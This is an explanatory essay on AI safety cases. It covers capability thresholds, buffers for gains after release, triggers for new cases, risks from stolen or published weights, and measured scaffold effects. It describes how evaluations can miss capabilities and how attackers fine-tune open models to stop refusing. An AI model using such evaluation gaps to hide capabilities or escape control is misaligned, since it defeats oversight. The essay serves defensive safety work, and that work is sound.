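# Allowing for later capability gains in AI safety cases, and deciding when a new case is needed

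## What a safety case is and why it needs an allowance for later gains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, and the offshore oil and rail industries took up the practice after disasters of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). The regulator sets a goal, and the company that builds the system has to show that the goal has been met. It is less certain that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but they acknowledge that critics find no robust evidence that it works and that industries adopt it mostly because it looks sound on its face.

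Since 2024 researchers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies. Unlike a reactor, a language model can in effect become more powerful when someone finds a better way to use it. So if a developer calls a model safe because of what it cannot do, the safety case needs an allowance for what the model may be able to do later, and a rule for deciding when that allowance is no longer enough.

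### The four components

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through an API (application programming interface). Customers send text to the developer's servers and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the model. The worry is that the model will help people with little technical skill break into computer systems.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In it, the developer describes the model and its training, states that access is only through the API, and lists the changes it may make without reopening the case. The scope also gives a validity period, which is how long people may rely on the case unless something forces an earlier review. The paper gives two years as an example.

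The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In one example, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below one in ten million. An objective must concern an outcome. "We ran the best available tests" does not qualify, because a developer could run all of them and still release a dangerous system.

The evidence consists of test results, expert judgements, forecasts and records of what the developer did. The arguments connect that evidence to the objectives, and the developer has some choice about which kind to make.

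### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is not capable of causing the harm (inability), that safeguards prevent it from doing so (control), that it would reliably behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety (deference). In the paper's analogy of a robber and a diamond, an inability argument is that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant.

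To build such an argument, the developer first asks a red team, a group that thinks like attackers, to list the ways people could use the model to cause the harm. Evaluators can't test a model on a real power station, so they design proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to cyberattacks. Its proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to extract a hidden string of characters from a vulnerable system. The developer has to show that the model does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, even when the evaluators give the model every help they can think of.

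All of that describes the model at the time of testing. Clymer and colleagues also require that the systems remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period during which they operate in their intended setting. Test results alone cannot establish this, because a claim about the model's ninth month in service is a forecast even if the tests were flawless.

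The inability argument is therefore the most vulnerable of the four to later gains. If a developer has good grounds for thinking that a model behaves well, those grounds can still hold after a new tool makes the model more effective. Safeguards may also hold against a somewhat stronger model, though not indefinitely, because Clymer and colleagues base control arguments on the claim that users and AI systems are *unable* to get past the safeguards. An inability argument gives no reason to call the model safe once it can do the dangerous thing.

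The gains can come from several sources. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps learning after release and works out missing steps towards a biological weapon from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. They also expect that red teams will usually fail to find the best software to put around a model, so users may find something better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can improve after their initial development when given more computation for each answer.

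Even on the day of the test, the result is less certain than it looks. Performance depends heavily on the prompt and the particular test examples, and the same report concludes that this makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given task. Although one success is enough to show that a model has an ability, even a thousand failures could be the result of poor prompting.

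Feakins and colleagues make the more basic objection that an AI developer who argues from a model's failure on proxy tasks has little evidence besides tests. Aerospace engineers, they point out, consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the case. The objection seems right as a description of inability arguments, and an allowance for later gains answers only part of it. The allowance extends the argument to cover a later period, but it does not address the lack of evidence from design decisions made before the tests.

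How much longer developers can argue from inability depends on the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. A year later, that position had become hard to hold in biology. Several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Buhl and colleagues had already doubted that inability would remain the main argument in the long run. Developers can still use it wherever a model falls well short of a particular danger, and they can try to measure how far short it falls.

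### Threshold, headroom and buffer

Suppose the developer in the example has a set of 100 hacking exercises. After trials with human beginners, its experts judge that a model able to solve 60 of the exercises would give a non-expert real help. Sixty is the capability threshold, the level above which the existing safety argument no longer holds. Actual developers often define their thresholds in words. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), had a "Critical" level and required additional safeguards for models that had reached it or that OpenAI forecast would reach it.

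The example model solves 30 exercises, which is 30 below the threshold. This distance between measured capability and the threshold is its headroom. Clymer and colleagues use "margin of safety" in much the same sense and want it to be large, because it is hard to rule out that software later built around the model will make it dangerous.

Suppose the developer sets aside 20 of those 30 exercises of headroom as a buffer for gains it expects after the assessment. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that protective measures then start at a lower level of capability than the one that would cause concern, so that the model remains below the worrying level even after people have improved it. If a model solved 45 exercises on test day, the developer would treat it as over the threshold of 60, because adding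 the buffer of 20 brings it to 65.

That leaves 10 exercises of headroom for other errors in the estimate, including the chance that 30 was too low to begin with. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. For example, they might notice that the model found the hidden string but reported it in the wrong format, and rewrite the instructions. If a more patient team would have got the model to solve 34 exercises, the elicitation shortfall is 4. Those four don't count as a later gain, because the model could already solve them on test day. Where the risk calls for the most demanding standard, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep refining their methods until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. They also recommend conservative thresholds, because some users may still know tricks that the evaluators don't.

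Anything that makes a released model more capable counts as a post-deployment enhancement. Three kinds come up constantly:

- Prompting changes the text that goes into the model, for example by asking it to work through a problem step by step.
- Scaffolding is software around the model that structures its work, such as a program that lets it run a command, read the error message and try again.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually with far less computation than the original run; a developer might train the example model on a few thousand worked solutions to hacking exercises.

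According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), testing a model only through the direct API, without scaffolding, mischaracterises its safety if customers will later run it as an agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps.

### A published sketch of the allowance

Buhl and colleagues briefly sketch what a written allowance might look like, using a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters. Its developer used 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for pre-training, the large initial training run, and then fine-tuned the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API, while an AI assistant monitors for usage policy violations and flags them to staff.

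The assumptions in the scope include a buffer with two parts, one for a year of expected capability improvements from scaffolding and prompting, and one for "additional training using over 10% of pre-training compute". The developer must prepare a new safety case once these buffers have been surpassed. The sketch's evidence also includes an extrapolation of trends to forecast how post-deployment enhancements will affect capabilities, so the developer has to support the allowance like any other claim.

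The words "over 10%" are ambiguous. The natural reading is that the safety case covers extra training up to 10% of pre-training compute, and that anything beyond this needs a new case. For the imaginary model, that limit is 10^25 FLOP. Taken literally, the words put training runs larger than 10% inside the buffer and set no upper limit, so it is hard to see how anyone could exceed it.

Relying on that figure would be a mistake, because Buhl and colleagues present the whole sketch as an illustration of what a safety case might look like. They explicitly don't claim that a case like it would be good enough, even for the systems of the next few years. They also list how to incorporate post-deployment enhancements into inability arguments as an open question, though they think developers can make reasonable inability arguments in the meantime.

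### Allowance and trigger

The sketch combines an allowance and a trigger, which a developer needs to keep separate. An allowance is an amount of capability, which in the running example is 20 more exercises out of 100. A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that obliges the developer to re-assess the system or prepare a new case. It has to be something people can observe, such as a test result, a log entry or a date, because nobody observes "surpassing the buffer" directly.

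For extra training, the sketch includes a good trigger, because a developer can count the computation used, but it does not state how much more capable the model may become before the trigger is reached. A small run on well-chosen hacking data could add more dangerous skill than a much larger run on general text. For scaffolding and prompting, the sketch includes an allowance, "one year of expected improvements", but no trigger. The allowance is an amount of progress, oddly expressed as a length of time. Users may use it up in four months if progress is quick, or it may last three years if progress is slow.

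The developer in the example could fill the gaps as follows, on the simplifying assumption that gains add up.

| Source of later gains | Allowance | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding and prompting | 15 more exercises | A retest with the best public scaffolding reaches 45, or twelve months pass |
| Additional training | 5 more exercises | Total extra training reaches 10% of pre-training compute |

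Suppose somebody publishes a much better scaffold in the fifth month, and the model solves 48 exercises with it. The model is still below the threshold of 60, so nothing dangerous has happened yet. But the gain is 18 exercises against an allowance of 15, so the developer's forecast for the rest of the year has turned out wrong. With the retest in place, a new case is due at once, whereas with only the twelve-month date the developer would rely on the old case for another seven months. The opposite error does less harm, because if scaffolds have barely improved when the date arrives, the developer has only redone some paperwork early.

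A trigger is also useful only to the extent that the developer can act on it. The developer in the example can switch off the API. If it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people would have copies, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take such a system offline. A retest in the fifth month would then come too late to withdraw the model, so the allowance for later gains would have had to be large enough at release.

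## Choosing which improvements the buffer must cover

Before a developer can size a buffer, it has to decide which improvements to cover, based on who could make them, how, and over what period. The developer in the hacking example set aside 15 exercises for scaffolding and prompting and 5 for additional training. Those figures depend on customers having access to the model only through the API. If the developer published the weights, anyone could train the model for months without the developer knowing, and nobody would be tracking how much computation they used.

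The scope lists the changes that the safety case permits, so a developer can deal with a possible improvement in two ways. It can exclude the improvement from the scope and promise a new case before allowing it, or it can include the improvement and make the buffer large enough to cover it. An exclusion is only as good as the developer's ability to enforce it. For example, excluding use by thieves from the scope would not prevent a theft. Buhl and colleagues note that the case may have to explain how the developer will prevent uses outside the scope.

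### Who controls each route

For the example model, the main routes compare as follows. The last row applies only if the developer gives up the API restriction.

| Route | What the developer can see | What it can limit or reverse | Where the improvement belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own updates | Everything | It can delay or undo any update | Scope, except for small updates it wants to make without retesting |
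| Customers' prompts and scaffolding | Text going in and out | It can close accounts and cap requests, but cannot erase a published technique | Buffer |
| Fine-tuning service | Training data and the finished model | It can refuse a job or delete the result | Scope if it tests each finished model, otherwise buffer |
| New tools | Its own tools; customers' tools only through the text they exchange with the model | It can withdraw its own tools | Scope for its own tools, buffer for customers' |
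| More computation per answer | Computation used per answer and per account | It can cap both | Scope up to the tested cap, buffer for repeated attempts |
| Stolen weights | Possibly nothing | Nothing after the theft | Buffer |
| Published weights | Modified versions that people post publicly | Nothing after release | Buffer |

The developer's own updates are the easiest to handle because the developer chooses when to release them. If it retests before every release, the buffer doesn't have to cover these updates. A developer that makes small changes every week may prefer to allow some of them within the scope, in which case the buffer must cover their combined effect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend retesting the affected components after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use,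 agent abilities or mode of release. They wrote the list for models with published weights, but it suits hosted models just as well.

Customers' scaffolding is harder to deal with because it runs on their own computers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need less of a buffer if it analyses the text going in and out of its API and responds by restricting features or how often customers can use it. These controls slow down an individual customer but do little about a technique that has become public, since other customers can pick it up too. Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to follow leaderboards, code repositories and new papers to learn what people are building, but they concede that the resulting picture is always imperfect and that some people have reasons to hide their improvements.

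With a fine-tuning service, customers upload examples, and the developer trains and hosts a private copy of the model. The developer can therefore run the hacking exercises on each copy before switching it on. Reading the uploaded data would be a weaker check, because training a model in harmless skills, such as general science or ordinary security work, can also give it a dangerous one, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

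A developer can cap the computation a model uses per answer and test the model at that cap. This matters most for reasoning models, because they benefit from extra computation. But a user can still ask the same question many times. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system. So even with a cap per answer, the buffer must cover some gains from repeated attempts, and how much it must cover depends on the attack.

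Someone who steals the model escapes all of these controls. Good security makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit what a thief can do with the model. Eli and Joel, two researchers who worked on risk assessment with the organisation SaferAI, argue that any assessment of open, stolen or leaked models should take later enhancements into account, because people keep building more capable systems on a fixed model. A developer that wants to leave theft out of the buffer has to argue separately, with evidence about its security, that theft is unlikely enough to ignore.

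### How well equipped the attacker is

How much improvement the buffer must cover along each route depends on the attacker's resources. Goemans and colleagues make the same point about testing, where limited elicitation may be enough if the feared attacker is unsophisticated but needs to be much more thorough if the attacker is sophisticated.

The buffer for a non-expert attacker has to include whatever experts are likely to give away. The example developer fears people with little technical skill, who could not write a good scaffold but could download one. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of a model developer. They consider interaction between the levels more important than any single level, because a professional team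 can strip the safeguards from an open model and republish it for ordinary users to run.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has a test that fits this reasoning. To keep a model under its existing safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A footnote defines "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

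In the hacking example, a scaffold from a public repository would count, and so would fine-tuning on a few thousand published solutions. A government's private database of software vulnerabilities would not, although Goemans and colleagues warn that such data could make a model perform better than evaluators expect. A scaffold that took a company's engineers a year to build becomes widely accessible once somebody posts it online, so the developer also has to forecast what will become public during the validity period.

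In the same footnote, Anthropic set aside a buffer, which it called headroom, for two ways someone might use the model to create one that had reached a threshold. They might modify it through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it in the months after testing. The allowance for theft makes sense because the policy gave models below the threshold only the lower of its two defined levels of security, which Anthropic expected to stop most opportunistic attackers. The company added that estimating these future effects was very difficult given the state of research.

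The groups most able to steal a well-guarded model are often better equipped than the footnote's "moderately resourced group", which Anthropic did not quantify. Anthropic did not require its higher level of security to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. An inability argument that leaves the most capable thieves out of the buffer needs a similar reason.

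Wallace and colleagues assumed a much richer attacker when they tested gpt-oss before its release. Their attacker had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), could collect specialised data, and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last limit is sensible, because anyone who could build an equally capable model would gain little from gpt-oss. If the example developer assumed that such an attacker might obtain its stolen weights, it would struggle to defend an allowance of 5 exercises for training unless it had itself trained the model about as hard as that attacker could.

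### Published weights

Published weights cannot be recalled, and they are also hard to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a company hosting its own model can give every user a corrected version at once, whereas people running a downloaded model may never install the correction. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), they can also modify the model, host it themselves and pass it on where the developer cannot observe them.

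A trigger therefore cannot restore safety, and neither can a one-year validity period, because the copies keep working after the year ends. Suppose the example model gains 20 exercises a year, the developer's full allowance. It would go from 30 exercises to 50 by the end of the first year and 70 by the end of the second. That is past the threshold of 60, so a buffer that was adequate for the API would be too small for an open release.

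The buffer has to last for as long as the model is useful to an attacker. That period could end when a better model is just as easy to obtain, or when defences have improved so much that the old capability no longer matters. The developer controls neither date. Relying on better models to end the period is also risky. In assessing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases to how much the model would add to what was already available, but they warned that a series of open releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. If every developer assumes that the next open model will make its own irrelevant, no developer's buffer will cover the combined increase.

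A developer can measure some improvements before release. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks, to find out how capable a skilled attacker could make it. On average, the resulting model performed below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be under its "High" threshold in both areas. Measuring these gains directly is better than guessing at them, and the measurement can replace the part of the buffer meant for existing training methods, though it doesn't cover later ones. The team also used simple scaffolds and did not put back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. It acknowledged that attackers might gain from better scaffolds or from restoring those documents.

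Tse and colleagues go further and recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, since an open release reaches all four levels of attacker at once. They also favour releasing in stages. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, but staging gives the developer some months to see how much outsiders improve the model before it commits to that step.

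### Systems that learn in use

A safety case normally describes a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what happens when training continues after release. Its example is a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers legitimately discuss vulnerabilities with it, and after six months it has more knowledge of how to exploit them than it did when evaluators tested it. The tests no longer describe the deployed model, even though nobody attacked it or decided to update it.

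Memory is a milder problem than learning that changes the model's weights. An assistant that saves notes or looks up old conversations can become more effective while its weights stay the same, and the developer can inspect, limit or delete the notes. The developer can also test the model with a full memory instead of an empty one. Once learning has changed the weights, no one knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably. The developer could return to the version it tested, if it kept a copy, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

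The article proposes limits on drift, which would require the deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the tested one and trigger automatic re-evaluation if it moves too far. It acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed. Choosing how to measure distance is hard, because a small change in the weights could add a dangerous skill while a large one might only teach the model a company's coding style. An inability argument needs a measure of change in capability, which would mean retesting often. The article warns that a model may learn from the tests, but testing a copy with its learning switched off would avoid that problem.

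Until developers have reliable limits of this kind, it is prudent to exclude weight changes during use from the scope, and to test each batch of learning before releasing it as an ordinary update. This was a modest restriction at the start of 2026, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models.

### New tools on an unchanged model

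A buffer of 20 exercises assumes that later gains will let the model solve more hacking exercises of the sort it has already attempted. A new tool can break this assumption. Davidson and colleagues observe that some scaffolds let a model execute code, store memories or browse the web, which no language model can do alone, so a comparison with a larger model that lacks the tool means little. In one of their examples, researchers connected a system to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals. A developer that had tested the underlying model only on written chemistry questions could not have covered this ability by adding a few points to the score.

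Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, distinguish three sources of improvement that people often treat as one. Extra computation allows a more thorough search of the results that the model and its scaffold can already reach. Training during use changes the model. Rewriting the scaffold leaves the model unchanged but may make new results reachable, for example when a coding agent writes a script for isolating tests and later reuses it to check changes that it could not check before. They argue that current safety frameworks schedule re-assessment around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined.

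Their claim about scaffolds is a hypothesis. They describe an experiment that would test it by holding the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they did not run it. They also assume that an unchanged model has a capability ceiling. Even if it does, a developer can't use the ceiling to size a buffer without knowing where it is.

Some tools matter in one field but not in another. Wallace and colleagues found that a web browser contributed much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology but hardly helped with hacking. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. The safety case's scope can therefore list the kinds of tool that evaluators have tested, such as a browser and a command line, and require a fresh assessment before the developer adds another kind. Voiding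 the case for any new tool would be wasteful. Customers will connect their own tools, so evaluators also need to test the kinds that would remove an obstacle in the attack they fear. For example, if a model fails at hacking because it cannot keep track of a long operation, a tool for managing such operations matters more than a better search engine.

### The objection that no case could pass

If a buffer had to cover every possible enhancement, no inability argument would succeed. With unlimited further training, someone could turn a weak model into a strong one. A scaffold could send the difficult parts of an attack to a more capable model and use the original only to format the answer. Developers also can't list all future tools. One could therefore argue that the buffer is a formality, since its size depends on which enhancements the developer chose to leave out.

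The objection is correct that the developer has to leave some improvements out, but the developer can have reasons for choosing which ones. Gains that an attacker could obtain just as easily without the model are not a reason to withhold it. For the rest, Buhl and colleagues suggest narrowing the scope, for instance by writing a case for a specific application instead of a general release. The developer can also make the case valid for a shorter time. Suppose it expects scaffolding to add 30 exercises in a year instead of 15. With 5 more for training, the example model would reach 65 and the case would fail. If the case is valid for only six months and gains arrive steadily, scaffolding adds 15 and the model reaches 50.

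This reply works only for a developer that can enforce the narrower terms. A shorter validity period has no effect on published weights or stolen copies. Even with an API, the developer must be willing to withdraw the model on the date it has set, and Goemans and colleagues note that companies face strong incentives against doing so. Narrower terms also have a commercial cost, because fewer people can use the model, and for fewer purposes.

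Sometimes every scope that customers would accept leaves too little headroom. The developer then has to stop arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic adopted this rule in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards.

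## Estimating gains from prompting, scaffolding and tools

The example developer allowed 15 exercises for gains from a year of better scaffolding and prompting. To defend that number, it needs evidence of how much such techniques improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Researchers have been measuring this since 2023 and have found anything from no detectable gain to a tripled score.

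### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten extra points on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, training compute. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the technique. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps to calculate:

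1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the enhancement to a model with the same training compute, and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A useless enhancement has a gain of 1. If a model without the enhancement would need five times the training compute to match the enhanced one, the gain is 5. The method assumes that training is always efficient, so C is the least compute that could have produced p.

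One of their examples comes from Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who tested GPT-3 models on mathematical word problems. They had a model attempt 7,500 practice questions, 100 times each, and then fine-tuned it into a verifier that predicted which attempts were correct. For each new question, the original model wrote 100 answers and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had only had ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier improved performance by at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

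Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute. Running it took a lot of compute, because the system had to write and rate 100 answers to every question. Other techniques in the survey varied widely in how much they improved performance and how much compute they needed to run.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
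| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests, less on others | About 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 for arithmetic and factual questions, none for translation | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 on questions needing long answers | Unchanged |
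| Scaffold that explores and compares possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | About 200 times |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5. A company serving millions of customers might reject a technique that made every answer 200 times as expensive, but an attacker who needs only one good answer might still use it.

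To use these figures, the example developer has to convert them back into exercises. Suppose its tests of earlier models showed that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 exercises. A gain of 5 is then worth 20 × log₁₀ 5, or about 14 exercises, which the allowance of 15 would just cover. A gain of 26 is worth about 28 exercises and would take the model from 30 to 58, almost to the threshold of 60.

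That calculation assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Davidson and colleagues sometimes made the same assumption, and they acknowledged that some of the resulting values were implausibly high. For a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and submitted its most common answer, they calculated a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics test and 6 on another. A very large figure may mean only that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test.

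Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other people's papers, and those researchers had reasons to pick tests that suited their techniques. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the benefit of step-by-step prompting using a different family of models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless. They attributed the lower figures partly to less mathematical tasks and partly to the models behind the original estimate, the largest of which had too little training for their size. Extra compute had therefore improved those models less than it should have, which made the prompt look better by comparison.

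Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative in aggregate. Together, they are reasonable evidence that cheap techniques can matter a lot. They are a weaker basis for deciding how large a buffer should be, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the papers share, and a verifier that helps with word problems may not help with hacking at all.

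### METR's experiment

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published an experiment that measured such gains directly. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service and estimating unfamiliar quantities. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes.

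METR first tested the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, in a very simple scaffold. It then replaced the base version with those OpenAI released in March and June 2023. The success rate rose from 5% to 30%, which METR reports as a gain of 26 percentage points. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced about the same gain.

METR then made its own attempt to improve on the June version. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act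 as an agent.

The estimate could be too high or too low. METR had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could already do a few of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so OpenAI's contribution may look larger than it was. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, left several obvious techniques untried, and included few tasks that involved dangerous skills. OpenAI had probably put less effort into those skills, which might leave more room for easy improvement.

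Different starting points help reconcile the two studies. Davidson and colleagues counted OpenAI's instruction training as a separate enhancement, with a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions. In METR's experiment, that kind of training accounts for the jump from 5% to 30%. By the time METR started work on prompts and tools, GPT-4 no longer needed a set of solved examples to understand what a user wanted. METR also averaged over 12 families of tasks, whereas many of the gains in the survey came from techniques designed for the specific test being used.

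Their units also differ. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If a tenfold increase corresponds to 26 points on METR's tasks, an 8-point gain is equivalent to roughly doubling training compute, which is smaller than most gains in the survey.

For the example developer, the allowance therefore depends on which version of the model it tested. An allowance of 15 exercises might be ample for a model that had already completed its full agent training, but far too small for a base model. Even so, neither study provides much evidence about current models. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while some recent models are still improving at 50 million.

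### One model under different scaffolds

Some newer comparisons support METR's early conclusion. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested two popular commercial coding agents against its own generic scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply.

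*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a better scaffold could make an attack much cheaper without making the model more capable.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap isn't purely due to how the software organised the work. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only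 4 points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Claude model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks. Results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, fit the prediction better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores between 33.6% and 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. One of the newer models got 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer can't assume that its next model will need a smaller allowance.

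The most striking differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise earlier material instead of dropping it (compaction), the score rose to 38.3%, with one-sixth of the output tokens.

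*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes a similar jump on a restricted set of games. The foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

People other than the model's developer can also find such gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source scaffold with which Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with a published score of 30.16%. This is a supplier's account of its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

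ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a model plays, so a model that forgets what it has learned loses points for every wasted move. Forgetting may not lower scores as much in a hacking exercise. Still, the comparisons suggest that the choice of scaffold matters most when one of the scaffolds lacks something the model needs, such as its memory of earlier work. Adding features seems to help much less once every scaffold supplies the basics. The example developer can look for such gaps by reading the transcripts of failed exercises and checking what information the model had when it went wrong.

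Different scaffolds also solve different problems, which total scores don't show. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, but the five together solved 184, and only 52 problems were solved by all five. If the same ratio held for the example model, solving 30 exercises with the best single scaffold would imply solving about 38 with the best scaffold for each exercise. Some of the difference may be luck, because five runs of one scaffold would also solve more problems in total than one run. An attacker can exploit the difference whether or not it comes from luck. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds when the aim is to assess the model itself.

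Small tests make all these comparisons less certain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the scaffold changed. That is a difference of four tasks, and random variation between runs was about two tasks. The example developer should run its 100 exercises several times before attributing a change of three or four exercises to a new scaffold.

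### Larger computation budgets

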